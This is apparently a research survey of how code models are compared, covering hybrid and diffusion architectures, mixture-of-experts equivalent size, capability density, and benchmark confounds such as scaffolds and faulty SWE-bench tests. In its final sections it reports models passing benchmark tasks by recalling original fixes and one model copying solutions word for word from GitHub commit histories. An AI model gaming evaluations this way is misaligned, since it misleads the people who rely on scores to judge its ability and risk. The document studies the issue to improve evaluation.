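The best-matched large comparison of a hybrid with a transformer is the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo Hybrid*. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the institute's 6.8-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with recurrent ones. The replaced layers attended only to a limited window of earlier tokens, so Olmo 3 did not use full attention throughout. The researchers adjusted the new layers to keep the model's size and training speed close to the original's, and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens.

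The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. At equal cost per token, these are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2.0. But at the end of pretraining, the hybrid was behind on code:

| Stage | Code average: transformer | Code average: hybrid | LBPP: transformer | LBPP: hybrid |
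|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| After midtraining | 32.1 | 32.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| After long-context training | 30.9 | 32.4 | 17.7 | 16.8 |

The hybrid's gain would be below 1 if it were measured by code scores after pretraining, because code was one of the few areas where the hybrid did worse at that stage. This fits poorly with the theory in the same paper, where Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can represent certain formal problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can represent alone.

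Midtraining removed most of the difference. That comparison is less well matched, though, because Merrill and colleagues doubled the hybrid's batch size and merged two runs, as the institute had done for a larger Olmo 3 model. In their matched scaling experiments on smaller models, the hybrids again needed fewer tokens. The code scores above come from a single model size, so they can't show whether the hybrid's early weakness would grow or disappear in a larger model.

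Other comparisons of recurrent and attention layers cover more than one size but leave out code generation. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tests several mixtures of the two at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters on language understanding and recall. The larger models were also trained on five times as much data, so the effects of size and data can't be separated. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) covers three designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input. These designs did better than transformers on linguistic tests but worse at retrieving information from earlier text. Weak retrieval might matter more for code, where one wrong function name can break a program.

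### Gains in loss and gains in pass rate

Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar mismatch between loss and test scores. They trained several kinds of diffusion model and an autoregressive model, all with 1.7 billion parameters. One diffusion model, which learns to repair randomly replaced tokens instead of filling in hidden ones, had a worse loss than the autoregressive model but solved more of the GSM8K mathematics problems. They conclude that loss is useful for comparing diffusion models within one family but can be misleading for comparisons between families.

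Loss can get worse while test scores improve, even within a single training run. Ni and colleagues' autoregressive code model began to get worse at predicting unseen text while its benchmark scores were still rising. They suggest that a model trained on the same data many times becomes overconfident about tokens that don't matter to the task, which raises its loss without breaking its programs.

An evaluator interested in working programs should therefore set the target as a pass rate. With Krajewski and colleagues' formula, −ln Q = A/C^a, the compute needed for a pass rate Q is

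C = (A / −ln Q)^(1/a)

and the gain is the ratio of this quantity for the two methods. The drawback is noise. Suppose that a is 0.2 and that a model with a true pass rate of 50% scores 54% by luck, an error of about one standard error on 164 problems. The value of −ln Q falls from 0.693 to 0.616, which makes the model look as though it had about 1.8 times as much compute. A real gain of 1.5, like the hybrid's on loss, could easily disappear in an error of that size.

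### What should the comparison hold equal?

Two models can have the same number of parameters and the same training compute but need very different amounts of compute to generate an answer. An autoregressive model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens and processes each new token once. A whole-sequence diffusion model processes every token again at each step. Ni and colleagues calculate that, if both models take one step per token, the diffusion model uses 16 times as many FLOP for a 16-token answer and 4,700 times as many for a 4,096-token answer.

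The ranking can reverse if the comparison uses time instead of operations. A chip that generates one token at a time spends much of that time waiting for data from memory, so extra arithmetic may add little delay. Wang and colleagues cite reports of diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as autoregressive models of comparable accuracy, and up to ten times as fast for commercial systems. Diffusion models gain this speed by producing several tokens per step, which can also make the output worse.

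Block size involves the same trade-off. Of the diffusion designs in Wang and colleagues' experiments, those with four-token blocks need the least training compute. But when a server handles eight requests at once, the chip does about 32 operations for each byte it reads from memory with blocks of four, and about 256 with blocks of 32. An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 per byte before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A developer who mainly wants to minimize training compute would choose the short blocks, while one who mainly wants fast answers might choose the long ones.

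The ranking of Fan and colleagues' smaller models on code changed in this way. With the same compute for further training, the model that continued with autoregressive training did best when it generated one or two tokens at a time, but one trained directly by diffusion did better when the models generated 32 at once.

Hybrids can also save memory, which a comparison at equal size would not show. In Olmo Hybrid, each recurrent layer stores about 1 megabyte of information about the preceding text, compared with 16 megabytes for a limited-window attention layer in a common memory-saving design. A server could use the freed memory to handle more requests or longer files, even if the two models had the same pass rate.

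## How much does parameter count say about a code model?

A compute-equivalent gain compares models by training compute, which many developers don't disclose. Parameter counts are easier to find, at least for models that anyone can download, and they allow a similar comparison. A model's equivalent size is the number of parameters that a reference family of models needs to reach the same score. If S = f(N) is the curve of score against size in the reference family, a model that scores S has an equivalent size of

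N_eq = f⁻¹(S)

In other words, the evaluator finds the score on the curve and reads off the size.

### Other models on the Codex scale

Chen and colleagues used Codex as the reference family in this way. They judged GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, to be roughly equal to the 85-million-parameter Codex, which is about 30 times smaller. GPT-J, another open model, has 6 billion parameters and was roughly equal to the 300-million-parameter Codex, which is 20 times smaller. Both matches are generous to the larger models. Interpolating between the Codex sizes on a logarithmic scale gives smaller equivalents, and they change with the number of tries:

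| Model | pass@1 | Equivalent Codex size | pass@100 | Equivalent Codex size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 57 million | 21.4% | 76 million |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 11.6% | 200 million | 27.7% | 140 million |

Even on a single benchmark, the ratio between a model's parameter count and that of an equally good Codex model depends on how many tries each gets per problem. GPT-Neo has about 48 times as many parameters as the Codex model that matches it with one try, and about 35 times as many as the one that matches it with a hundred. For GPT-J, the ratio rises from about 30 to 43.

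Most of the difference comes from training data. Only 8% of the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-Neo and GPT-J, is GitHub code. Before it was trained on code, the 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved no HumanEval problems and did worse than even the 12-million-parameter Codex. On this test, training on code more than made up for a 1,000-fold difference in size, with no change in architecture.

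Fine-tuning Codex further on correct standalone functions took fewer than 10 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting models as one or two orders of magnitude more parameter-efficient. That looks high given the average gains they report, 6.5 points on pass@1 and 15.1 points on pass@100. Adding those averages to each Codex model's score and interpolating again gives a factor of only about three to eight for the sizes where the result stays within the Codex range. The gain at a particular size could be larger than the average.

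Equivalent size can also describe a model whose real size is unknown. Chen and colleagues judged the largest free model from Tabnine, a code-completion company, equivalent to the 12-million-parameter Codex.

### Total or active parameters?

For a mixture of experts, it isn't even clear which parameter count to use. In each expert layer, a small router network sends a token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number determines most of the computation per token. Neither number is the size of a dense model with the same ability. The total is usually too high an estimate and the active number too low, so an informal rule of thumb takes the geometric mean:

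dense equivalent ≈ √(total × active)

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, give two cases that can test this rule. DeepSeekMoE has 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, close to the 6.7 billion the rule predicts. Their own model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters, with only 0.85 billion active. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion, but the rule predicts 3.9 billion.

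The active count has some theoretical support. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) proves upper limits on the error of a simplified mixture of experts. These limits depend on active parameters in the same way that a dense network's limits depend on total parameters, but with an added term for the number of ways the router can choose experts. Zoubeirou a Mayaki calls the result a conservative baseline because it covers the worst case. When a real mixture does better than its active count suggests, as both of these models did, the reason must be something the worst case ignores, such as experts that specialise.

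### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group propose a measure called efficiency leverage, which is how many times as much compute a dense transformer needs to reach the same loss as a mixture-of-experts model. If both models train on the same number of tokens, this is roughly the ratio of the dense model's parameters to the mixture's active parameters. With an efficiency leverage of 7, a mixture with 1 billion active parameters would then match a dense model with about 7 billion parameters.

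Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models, with up to 28 billion parameters, and varied one design feature at a time. The most important feature was the activation ratio, the share of experts that process each token. They kept the computation per token constant and added experts until only 0.8% were active. At every compute budget they tested, loss was lowest at that ratio.

The second feature was granularity G, defined as twice the model's width divided by the width of one expert. A higher value means more and smaller experts. Loss fell until G reached about 12 and then rose again. The advantage over dense models also grew with training compute. The fitted formula combines all three effects:

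EL = (A + 0.0163)^x

x = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 0.117 log₂ G + 0.0167 (log₂ G)²

These logarithm bases reproduce the paper's predictions. For A = 3.1%, G = 12 and C = 10²² FLOP, x is about −0.65 and the leverage is about 7.2, in line with the paper's prediction of more than 7. For the same design, the formula gives 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 11.5 at 10²⁴, but the experiments behind it stopped at 3 × 10²⁰. The constant 0.0163 limits the leverage however few of the experts are active, and at 10²² FLOP and G = 12 the limit is about 15.

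The 3.1% is a share of experts, not of parameters. Attention layers and some other parts of the network process every token, so the active share of parameters is higher. Ling-mini-beta uses 3.4% of its experts for each token but 4.9% of its parameters.

To test the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta and the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute. By the end, their losses differed by about 0.01, and Ling-mini-beta averaged slightly higher across all the benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0).

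On eight code tests, Ling-mini-beta led the dense model by 39.8 to 36.9. About 70% of that lead comes from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests for each problem, where Ling-mini-beta scored 51.8 and the dense model 35.4. But Ling-mini-beta scored only 35.4 on HumanEval. Extra tests cannot raise the score of a given set of programs, so the team must have run the two versions differently. Without HumanEval+, the lead is 0.9 points. The two models are therefore about equal on code, as the formula predicted. This is only one pair of models, though, and Ling-mini-beta needs nearly three times as much memory to store its parameters.

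Earlier researchers had found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models over dense models fades beyond a certain scale. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to the earlier work's use of a fixed dataset. They find that, for a given amount of compute, an MoE model does best with less computation per token and more tokens than a dense model, so training both on the same fixed dataset can leave the MoE model undertrained.

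### How many parameters should be active?

Tian and colleagues found that fewer active experts were always better. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. Zhao, Fu and colleagues ran 446 experiments at Tencent and concluded that loss is lowest when a model of about 20 billion parameters activates 43% of them and a model of a trillion activates 20%.

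Zhao and colleagues' full formula has separate terms for the number of active experts and for the share of them that process every token. With both at their best values, it reduces to approximately

L = 1.818 + 39.7/N^0.238 + 31.1/N_a^0.238 + 0.073 N_a/N + 27,129/D^0.469

where N is the total number of parameters and N_a is the active number. Raising N_a has two opposite effects. It shrinks the third term but increases the fourth, because with N fixed, a larger N_a means fewer and larger experts.

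The results appear to contradict each other because the two teams held different quantities constant. Zhao and colleagues fixed the total size, so activating more parameters also meant more computation per token. Tian and colleagues fixed the computation per token and let the total size grow. In Zhao and colleagues' formula, a larger N always lowers the loss if N_a is constant, which agrees with Tian and colleagues' result.

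Activating more parameters takes more compute, so Zhao and colleagues also looked for the point at which activating another 1% of the parameters would lower the loss by less than 0.005. They found it at 5% to 9%, and most of the large open models they list activate at least that much. Kimi K2 activates about 3%, or 32 billion of its trillion parameters.

Some of the differences between the two laws are real. Zhao and colleagues find that about seven active experts is best at any size, while Ling-mini-beta uses 13. Tian and colleagues recommend a single shared expert (one that processes every token), while Zhao and colleagues find that shared experts should make up 31% of the active experts, or about two out of seven. These choices matter little, since Zhao and colleagues find that the loss changes by less than 0.001 across a fairly wide range of values.

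The laws differ more importantly in how well they can give a dense equivalent. Tian and colleagues trained dense models and built the comparison into their formula. Getting a dense equivalent from Zhao and colleagues' formula requires setting N_a equal to N, and it is unclear what the fourth term should then mean, since a dense model has no experts to make fewer or larger. For a model of Ling-mini-beta's size, keeping that term gives a dense equivalent of about 8 billion parameters, and dropping it for the dense model gives about 3.5 billion. The measured 6.1 billion lies between them, but the range is too wide to be useful.

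Both formulas predict loss, not pass rates, and neither team fitted its formula to code alone. The formulas can help a developer choose a design, but they don't establish how much better a sparse model will be at programming.

### Four open code models on the same tests

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, tested two dense code models and two mixtures of experts, all from Alibaba's Qwen team, on six Python benchmarks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones such as Qwen3-Coder-Next are missing. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first try, without any help with reasoning:

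| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | HumanEval | MBPP | MHPP | BigCodeBench | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (dense) | 7 billion | 7 billion | 78.0 | 57.2 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (dense) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 89.6 | 57.0 | 47.6 | 29.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (mixture) | 30 billion | 3 billion | 92.1 | 53.2 | 45.2 | 31.8 | 56.9 |
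| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B (mixture) | 480 billion | 35 billion | 93.9 | 61.4 | 51.4 | 31.8 | 60.0 |

(The paper prints an average of 44.65 for the first model, but it appears to have swapped that figure with the one in the next column. The six scores average 43.59.)

The 30-billion-parameter mixture matches the 32-billion-parameter dense model with less than a tenth of the active parameters. The geometric-mean rule predicts that it would match a dense model of 9.5 billion parameters. But the mixture belongs to a later generation and was trained on different data, which the Codex comparisons show can make a large difference by itself. Its result therefore can't be credited to the architecture as Ling-mini-beta's can.

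The larger mixture has 16 times as many total parameters as the smaller one and nearly 12 times as many active ones, but its average is only 3.1 points higher. Each average has a standard error of up to about 1.3 points from the choice of problems and the single try at each, so a gap of 3.1 points would not be significant in an unpaired comparison. GPT-5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, averaged 59.8 on the same tests, slightly below the larger mixture. At this level, these benchmarks seem to distinguish poorly between models of different sizes.

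On MBPP, the smallest dense model beats a mixture-of-experts model with more than four times as many total parameters, by 57.2 to 53.2. The result is less surprising given that the dense model has more than twice as many active parameters. The scores suggest that Jin and colleagues used 500 problems, in which case the four-point gap is short of the roughly six points needed for significance in an unpaired test. When GPT-5-Mini gave the models a written plan for each problem, the order reversed, with the mixture scoring 58.2 and the dense model 52.6.

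The differences between sizes narrowed more generally when Jin and colleagues gave each model a chain of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rose to 53.2, and the other three ended up between 58.9 and 59.9. The gap between the two dense models shrank from 13.2 points to 5.7. Presumably much of the larger dense model's advantage had come from reasoning that another model could supply. An equivalent size measured without such help would therefore not apply to a code model in a system that provides it.

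### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, turned equivalent size into a measure of progress. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N_eq / N

where N is its actual number of parameters. A density of 2 means that the reference family needs twice as many parameters to reach the same score. With Codex as the reference family, for example, GPT-J would have a density of about 0.05 by Chen and colleagues' estimate.

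Xiao and colleagues built their reference curve in two steps. They first trained six sizes of small model, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted the models' loss on benchmark answers:

L = aN^−α + bD^−β

Most of these models did no better than guessing on the benchmarks themselves, so for the second step the researchers used stronger public models to fit an S-curve that converts loss into a score. To find a model's equivalent size, they converted its score back to a loss, then calculated how many parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to reach that loss.

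They applied this to 29 open base models, using five benchmarks. Two of these, HumanEval and MBPP, test coding, and the others cover general knowledge, logical reasoning and mathematics. The highest density reached by any model so far followed

ln ρ_max = At + B

with A ≈ 0.007 per day. That is a doubling every 3.3 months, or about a twelvefold increase each year. If the trend held, a developer could match today's best open model with half as many parameters in a little over three months. Xiao and colleagues note that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models. It describes models up to late 2024 and mixes code with other skills, so it isn't a growth rate for code models today.

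Density is also very sensitive to small changes in score near the top of a benchmark. Suppose each tenfold increase in the reference family's size adds 1 to the log-odds of its score, which is close to what Codex showed on pass@100. A rise from 50% to 52% multiplies the equivalent size by 1.2, while a rise from 95% to 97% multiplies it by 3.4. A few memorised problems could therefore more than triple a strong model's density. Tuning models to popular benchmarks would have the same effect, and the trend follows only the record-holders, which are the models most likely to have benefited from it.

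Longer training raises density too, because the measure counts parameters and ignores the compute that went into them. By Luo and colleagues' Chinchilla fit for code, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have the same loss as one with 3.2 billion trained on 1 trillion. Its density would be 3.2 relative to that second model's family, although nobody had improved the architecture, the data or the training method. (The calculation extrapolates far beyond the 128 billion tokens in the fit, so the exact figure is only illustrative.)

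Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, raises a similar problem, because N excludes the larger model's parameters even though the small model could owe much of its score to that model. Xiao and colleagues compared some models with versions that developers had compressed by distillation or by pruning (removing parts of the network), and the compressed versions usually had lower density than the originals. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't settle the matter for a new small model that learns partly from text or code written by a much larger one.

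The researchers also have an interest in the result because they developed MiniCPM, a family of models small enough to run on personal devices, which Tsinghua University describes as having high capability density. They trained the reference models on MiniCPM's training data, and the paper's main example of the trend is a 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM model that matches or beats Mistral-7B, which was released four months earlier. A different reference family could change both the ranking and the doubling time, though the measure may still be sound.

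The density of a mixture-of-experts model depends on whether total or active parameters are counted. With the Qwen2.5 coders as the reference family, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B has an equivalent size of about 32 billion parameters. Its density is about 1.1 by total parameters and about 11 by active ones. The first figure is more useful to someone short of memory, and the second to someone paying for computation.

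## How much of a score comes from the test and not from the model?

Equivalent size and capability density both start from a benchmark score, and a score depends on more than the model. The prompt, the scaffold, the time allowed and the quality of the tests all affect it. A simple way to separate these influences is

S = m + c + d

where S is the score, m is the model's average effect, c is the average effect of the test conditions, and d is whatever remains for this particular model under these particular conditions. When two models take a test under the same conditions, the difference between their scores is

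S₁ − S₂ = (m₁ − m₂) + (d₁ − d₂)

A prompt that adds five points to every model's score doesn't affect a comparison of sizes, because the shared effect c cancels out. But if a prompt adds ten points to a small model's score and nothing to a large model's, it shrinks the gap between them by ten points, even though both models got the same prompt.

### Prompts that favour one size

Jin and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt on their Qwen code models. The table gives the average pass rates of the smallest and largest over six Python benchmarks:

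| Prompt | 7 billion, dense | 480 billion, mixture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 43.6 | 60.0 | 16.4 |
| "Let's think step by step" added | 44.7 | 54.3 | 9.6 |
| A plan by GPT-5-Mini added | 49.8 | 61.6 | 11.8 |
| Long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 added | 53.2 | 59.9 | 6.7 |

The larger model leads in every row, but its lead varies from 6.7 to 16.4 points.

Asking the largest model to think step by step lowered its average score by 5.8 points. Jin and colleagues attribute the drop to faulty reasoning, but about half of it comes from BigCodeBench, where both mixture-of-experts models fell from 31.76% to 14.19%. Two models of such different sizes would be unlikely to get exactly the same scores through reasoning alone. The scoring software may have failed to extract the code from some of their longer answers, in which case reasoning doesn't explain the whole drop.

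Prompts can also lower the scores of larger models more than those of smaller ones. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code when the examples in the prompt contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and that this gap grew with model size. Codex had learned to continue the code it was given, and larger models were better at matching that code, whether it was good or bad. Telling Codex to write correct code helped only a little. Developers now train models to follow instructions, so the effect may be weaker today, but a benchmark with carelessly written code in its prompts could still underrate the larger models most.

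### The form of the specification

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) asked six models to build the same task-management program. ("Architecture" here means the program's design, not the neural network's.) Canedo wrote the specification in five formats with the same content, from plain prose to typed code interfaces, and gave each model three attempts per format. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six models, graded the results from 1 to 10.

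Sonnet's average differed by only 0.17 points between its best and worst formats, compared with 1.67 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer. Sonnet led Haiku by 2.8 points with a prose specification, but by 1.2 with a specification in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web interfaces.

The factor of ten is unreliable, however. Given how much the three attempts at each format varied, chance alone would make the best and worst of the five format averages differ by about 1.0 points for Sonnet and 1.2 for Haiku. Sonnet's difference of 0.17 is therefore surprisingly small, and Haiku's 1.67 is not much more than chance could produce. The smaller OpenAI model also didn't vary more than the larger one, with a difference of 0.83 for GPT-5-mini and 0.92 for GPT-5.

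Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented 33% of the program's 25 required web routes when it got a prose specification and 100% when it got typed interfaces, but the whole improvement may come from two attempts. The model had three attempts with each of the five formats, and its results were all 33%, 67% or 100%. This suggests that the checking software found either all the routes in an attempt or none of them.

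Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) found no such link with size in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*. They tested ten models, from about 6 billion parameters up to commercial reasoning models, on 3,651 prompts altered to make the wording vaguer, remove a requirement or add typos. On HumanEval, where descriptions average only 231 characters, about four solutions went from failing to passing for every ten that went from passing to failing. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems also state constraints and give worked examples, the two kinds of change balanced out.

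Akli and colleagues conclude that the effect of such alterations depends on the structure of the prompt, not on model size or architecture. If so, vague wording mostly changes the shared effect c and does little harm to a comparison of sizes. Supplying a plan or a chain of reasoning can distort the comparison more, because it does part of the work that weaker models do poorly.

### How much does the scaffold add?

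Agents need a scaffold to read files, run commands and edit code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks in one standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. In another case, adding a helper that searches the code reversed the ranking of two models.

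*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites two studies with even larger differences, in which the same models' scores varied by 23.8 and 27.4 points between scaffolds. In the second study, however, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Most of these results also come from single runs, and Liu and Han cite work in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

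One study compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of rerunning a model with nothing changed. It ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent (a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line) and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a rerun. Changing the model altered 26%.

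On 445 easier tasks, most differences between scaffolds were small, but one was not. These are the pass rates from the first runs of three of the models:

| Scaffold | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9 |

The models rank in the same order in each scaffold, but Qwen3.8-27B leads Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 8.5 points in Claude Code and by only 3.5 in OpenCode. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) states that a comparison between models is valid when the scaffold is fixed. Such a comparison can show which model works better in that scaffold, but not how far apart the models are in general, because the term d₁ − d₂ remains.

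The OpenCode result for Qwen3.8-27B seems to come partly from a limit on the length of each response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the OpenCode attempts, 34 ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han then raised the limit on the 73 tasks where a response had hit it and ran each task twice. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, as expected, but the increase was not statistically significant.

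Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, also tested three open models in three scaffolds each, on 642 repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks:

| Model | Lowest pass rate | Highest pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

The weakest model seems far more sensitive to its scaffold, but stronger models have less room to vary because their scores are closer to 100%. Kimi K3 fails 2.3% of tasks in its best scaffold and 4.0% in its worst, while Inkling fails 8.4% and 15.9%, so both failure rates nearly double. The claim that scaffolds matter less for better models therefore depends partly on whether one compares percentage-point changes in score or relative changes in failure rate.

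### Time and reasoning

Evaluators also decide how long a model can work and how much it can reason before it answers. Dan and colleagues gave each system 50 minutes per task and graded whatever it had written by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 tasks and failed 13 of them. If it had solved those 13 with more time, its score would have risen from 94.9% to 96.9%, the same as GPT-6 Astra's. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, labelled "high", "xhigh" or "max", and two developers may use the same label for different amounts of reasoning.

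More reasoning doesn't always help. When Liu and Han turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning on the 45 hardest tasks, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. The 11-point drop is only about five tasks, so this is weak evidence that the effect of reasoning depends on the scaffold. But it shows why one run with reasoning and one without aren't enough to measure that effect.

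Two systems with the same score may also have used very different amounts of computation. In experiments by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but its pass rates differed by only 1.5 points. Computation could differ even more between a large model that reasons briefly and a small one that reasons at length, and their pass rates alone would not show this.

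### SWE-bench and its hidden requirements

Even when models are tested under identical conditions, the tests themselves may be wrong. SWE-bench is the best-documented example. Its developers published it in October 2023 and reported that Claude 2, the best model they tested, solved 1.96% of its problems.

Each problem comes from an issue that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue description and the code from before the fix. Its change passes only if certain tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests that used to succeed still do. The model can't see any of these tests.

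OpenAI found that some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct solutions and that some problem descriptions were too vague. OpenAI used the benchmark to help judge how risky its models were, and *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warns that faulty evaluations can lead developers to underestimate or overestimate performance in important risk categories. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems for OpenAI, which released the 500 that remained as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

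The best score on the new set rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI then checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious faults:

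- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were difficult for a strong model. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

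### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so from the problem's identification number alone.

Such memories can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

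More recently, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 422 of the 447 easier tasks in Liu and Han's experiment and 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest, or about 93% overall. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. Liu and Han had blocked internet access, so the model could not download the fixes. It may have remembered some of them or worked out the missing details from the surrounding code, or OpenAI's reviewers may have wrongly judged some problems impossible. The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

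Contamination, the presence of test problems in training data, can make comparisons between models of different sizes especially misleading. A larger model can memorize more of its training data, so the same leaked solutions could raise its score more than a smaller model's. A later model may also have been trained on more discussion of the benchmark. Akli and colleagues cite an estimate that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlaps with training datasets, so the problem isn't limited to SWE-bench.

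### Can a model score more than the share of sound tasks?

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, many of which require changes to several files. Within eight months, the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

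OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while engineers found 249 (34.1%). By either count, at most 73% of the tasks were sound, yet the best score was 80.3%.

One reason is that a broken task isn't always harder to pass. OpenAI describes four kinds of fault. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions can all make a correct solution fail. Tests with low coverage do the opposite, because they check only part of the requested change and let incomplete solutions pass. The score is therefore

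S = g p_g + l p_l + r p_r

where g, l and r are the shares of sound tasks, tasks with low-coverage tests and tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. The model's pass rates on the three groups are p_g, p_l and p_r.

OpenAI's agents classed 4.1% of the benchmark as having mainly low-coverage tests, which leaves 23.3% with other faults. A model that passed all the sound and low-coverage tasks but no others would score 76.7%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about 15% of the tasks with other faults, whose tests reject correct solutions. The engineers put low-coverage tests at 9.4%, and on their figures the model would have to pass about 20% of the tasks with other faults.

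Low-coverage tests therefore explain only part of the excess. A model could pass some of the other faulty tasks by guessing what the tests check, remembering the original fix, or copying it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past changes).

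Dan and colleagues measured how much copying can affect a score. One leading model had copied the original solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks are almost 16% of the benchmark, far more than the few points left to explain, though this may not be the model or the run that scored 80.3%.

The excess may also be smaller than OpenAI's figures imply. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. If 15% are, a model could score 85% without passing any unsolvable tasks.

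### Repairing the tests

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI (which released the original benchmark) and Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They discarded 89 tasks and kept 642. Of the 480, 223 needed changes only to the files used for grading, so OpenAI would not call all 480 broken.

Engineers repaired the tasks by adding missing requirements to the instructions, and left the hidden tests almost entirely alone. For many of these repairs, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new instructions. No model had passed one original task, which asked for the names of installed Mac applications but didn't say to remove the ".app" ending. Once the instructions mentioned the ending, all five systems that tried the task solved it, although nobody had changed the models.

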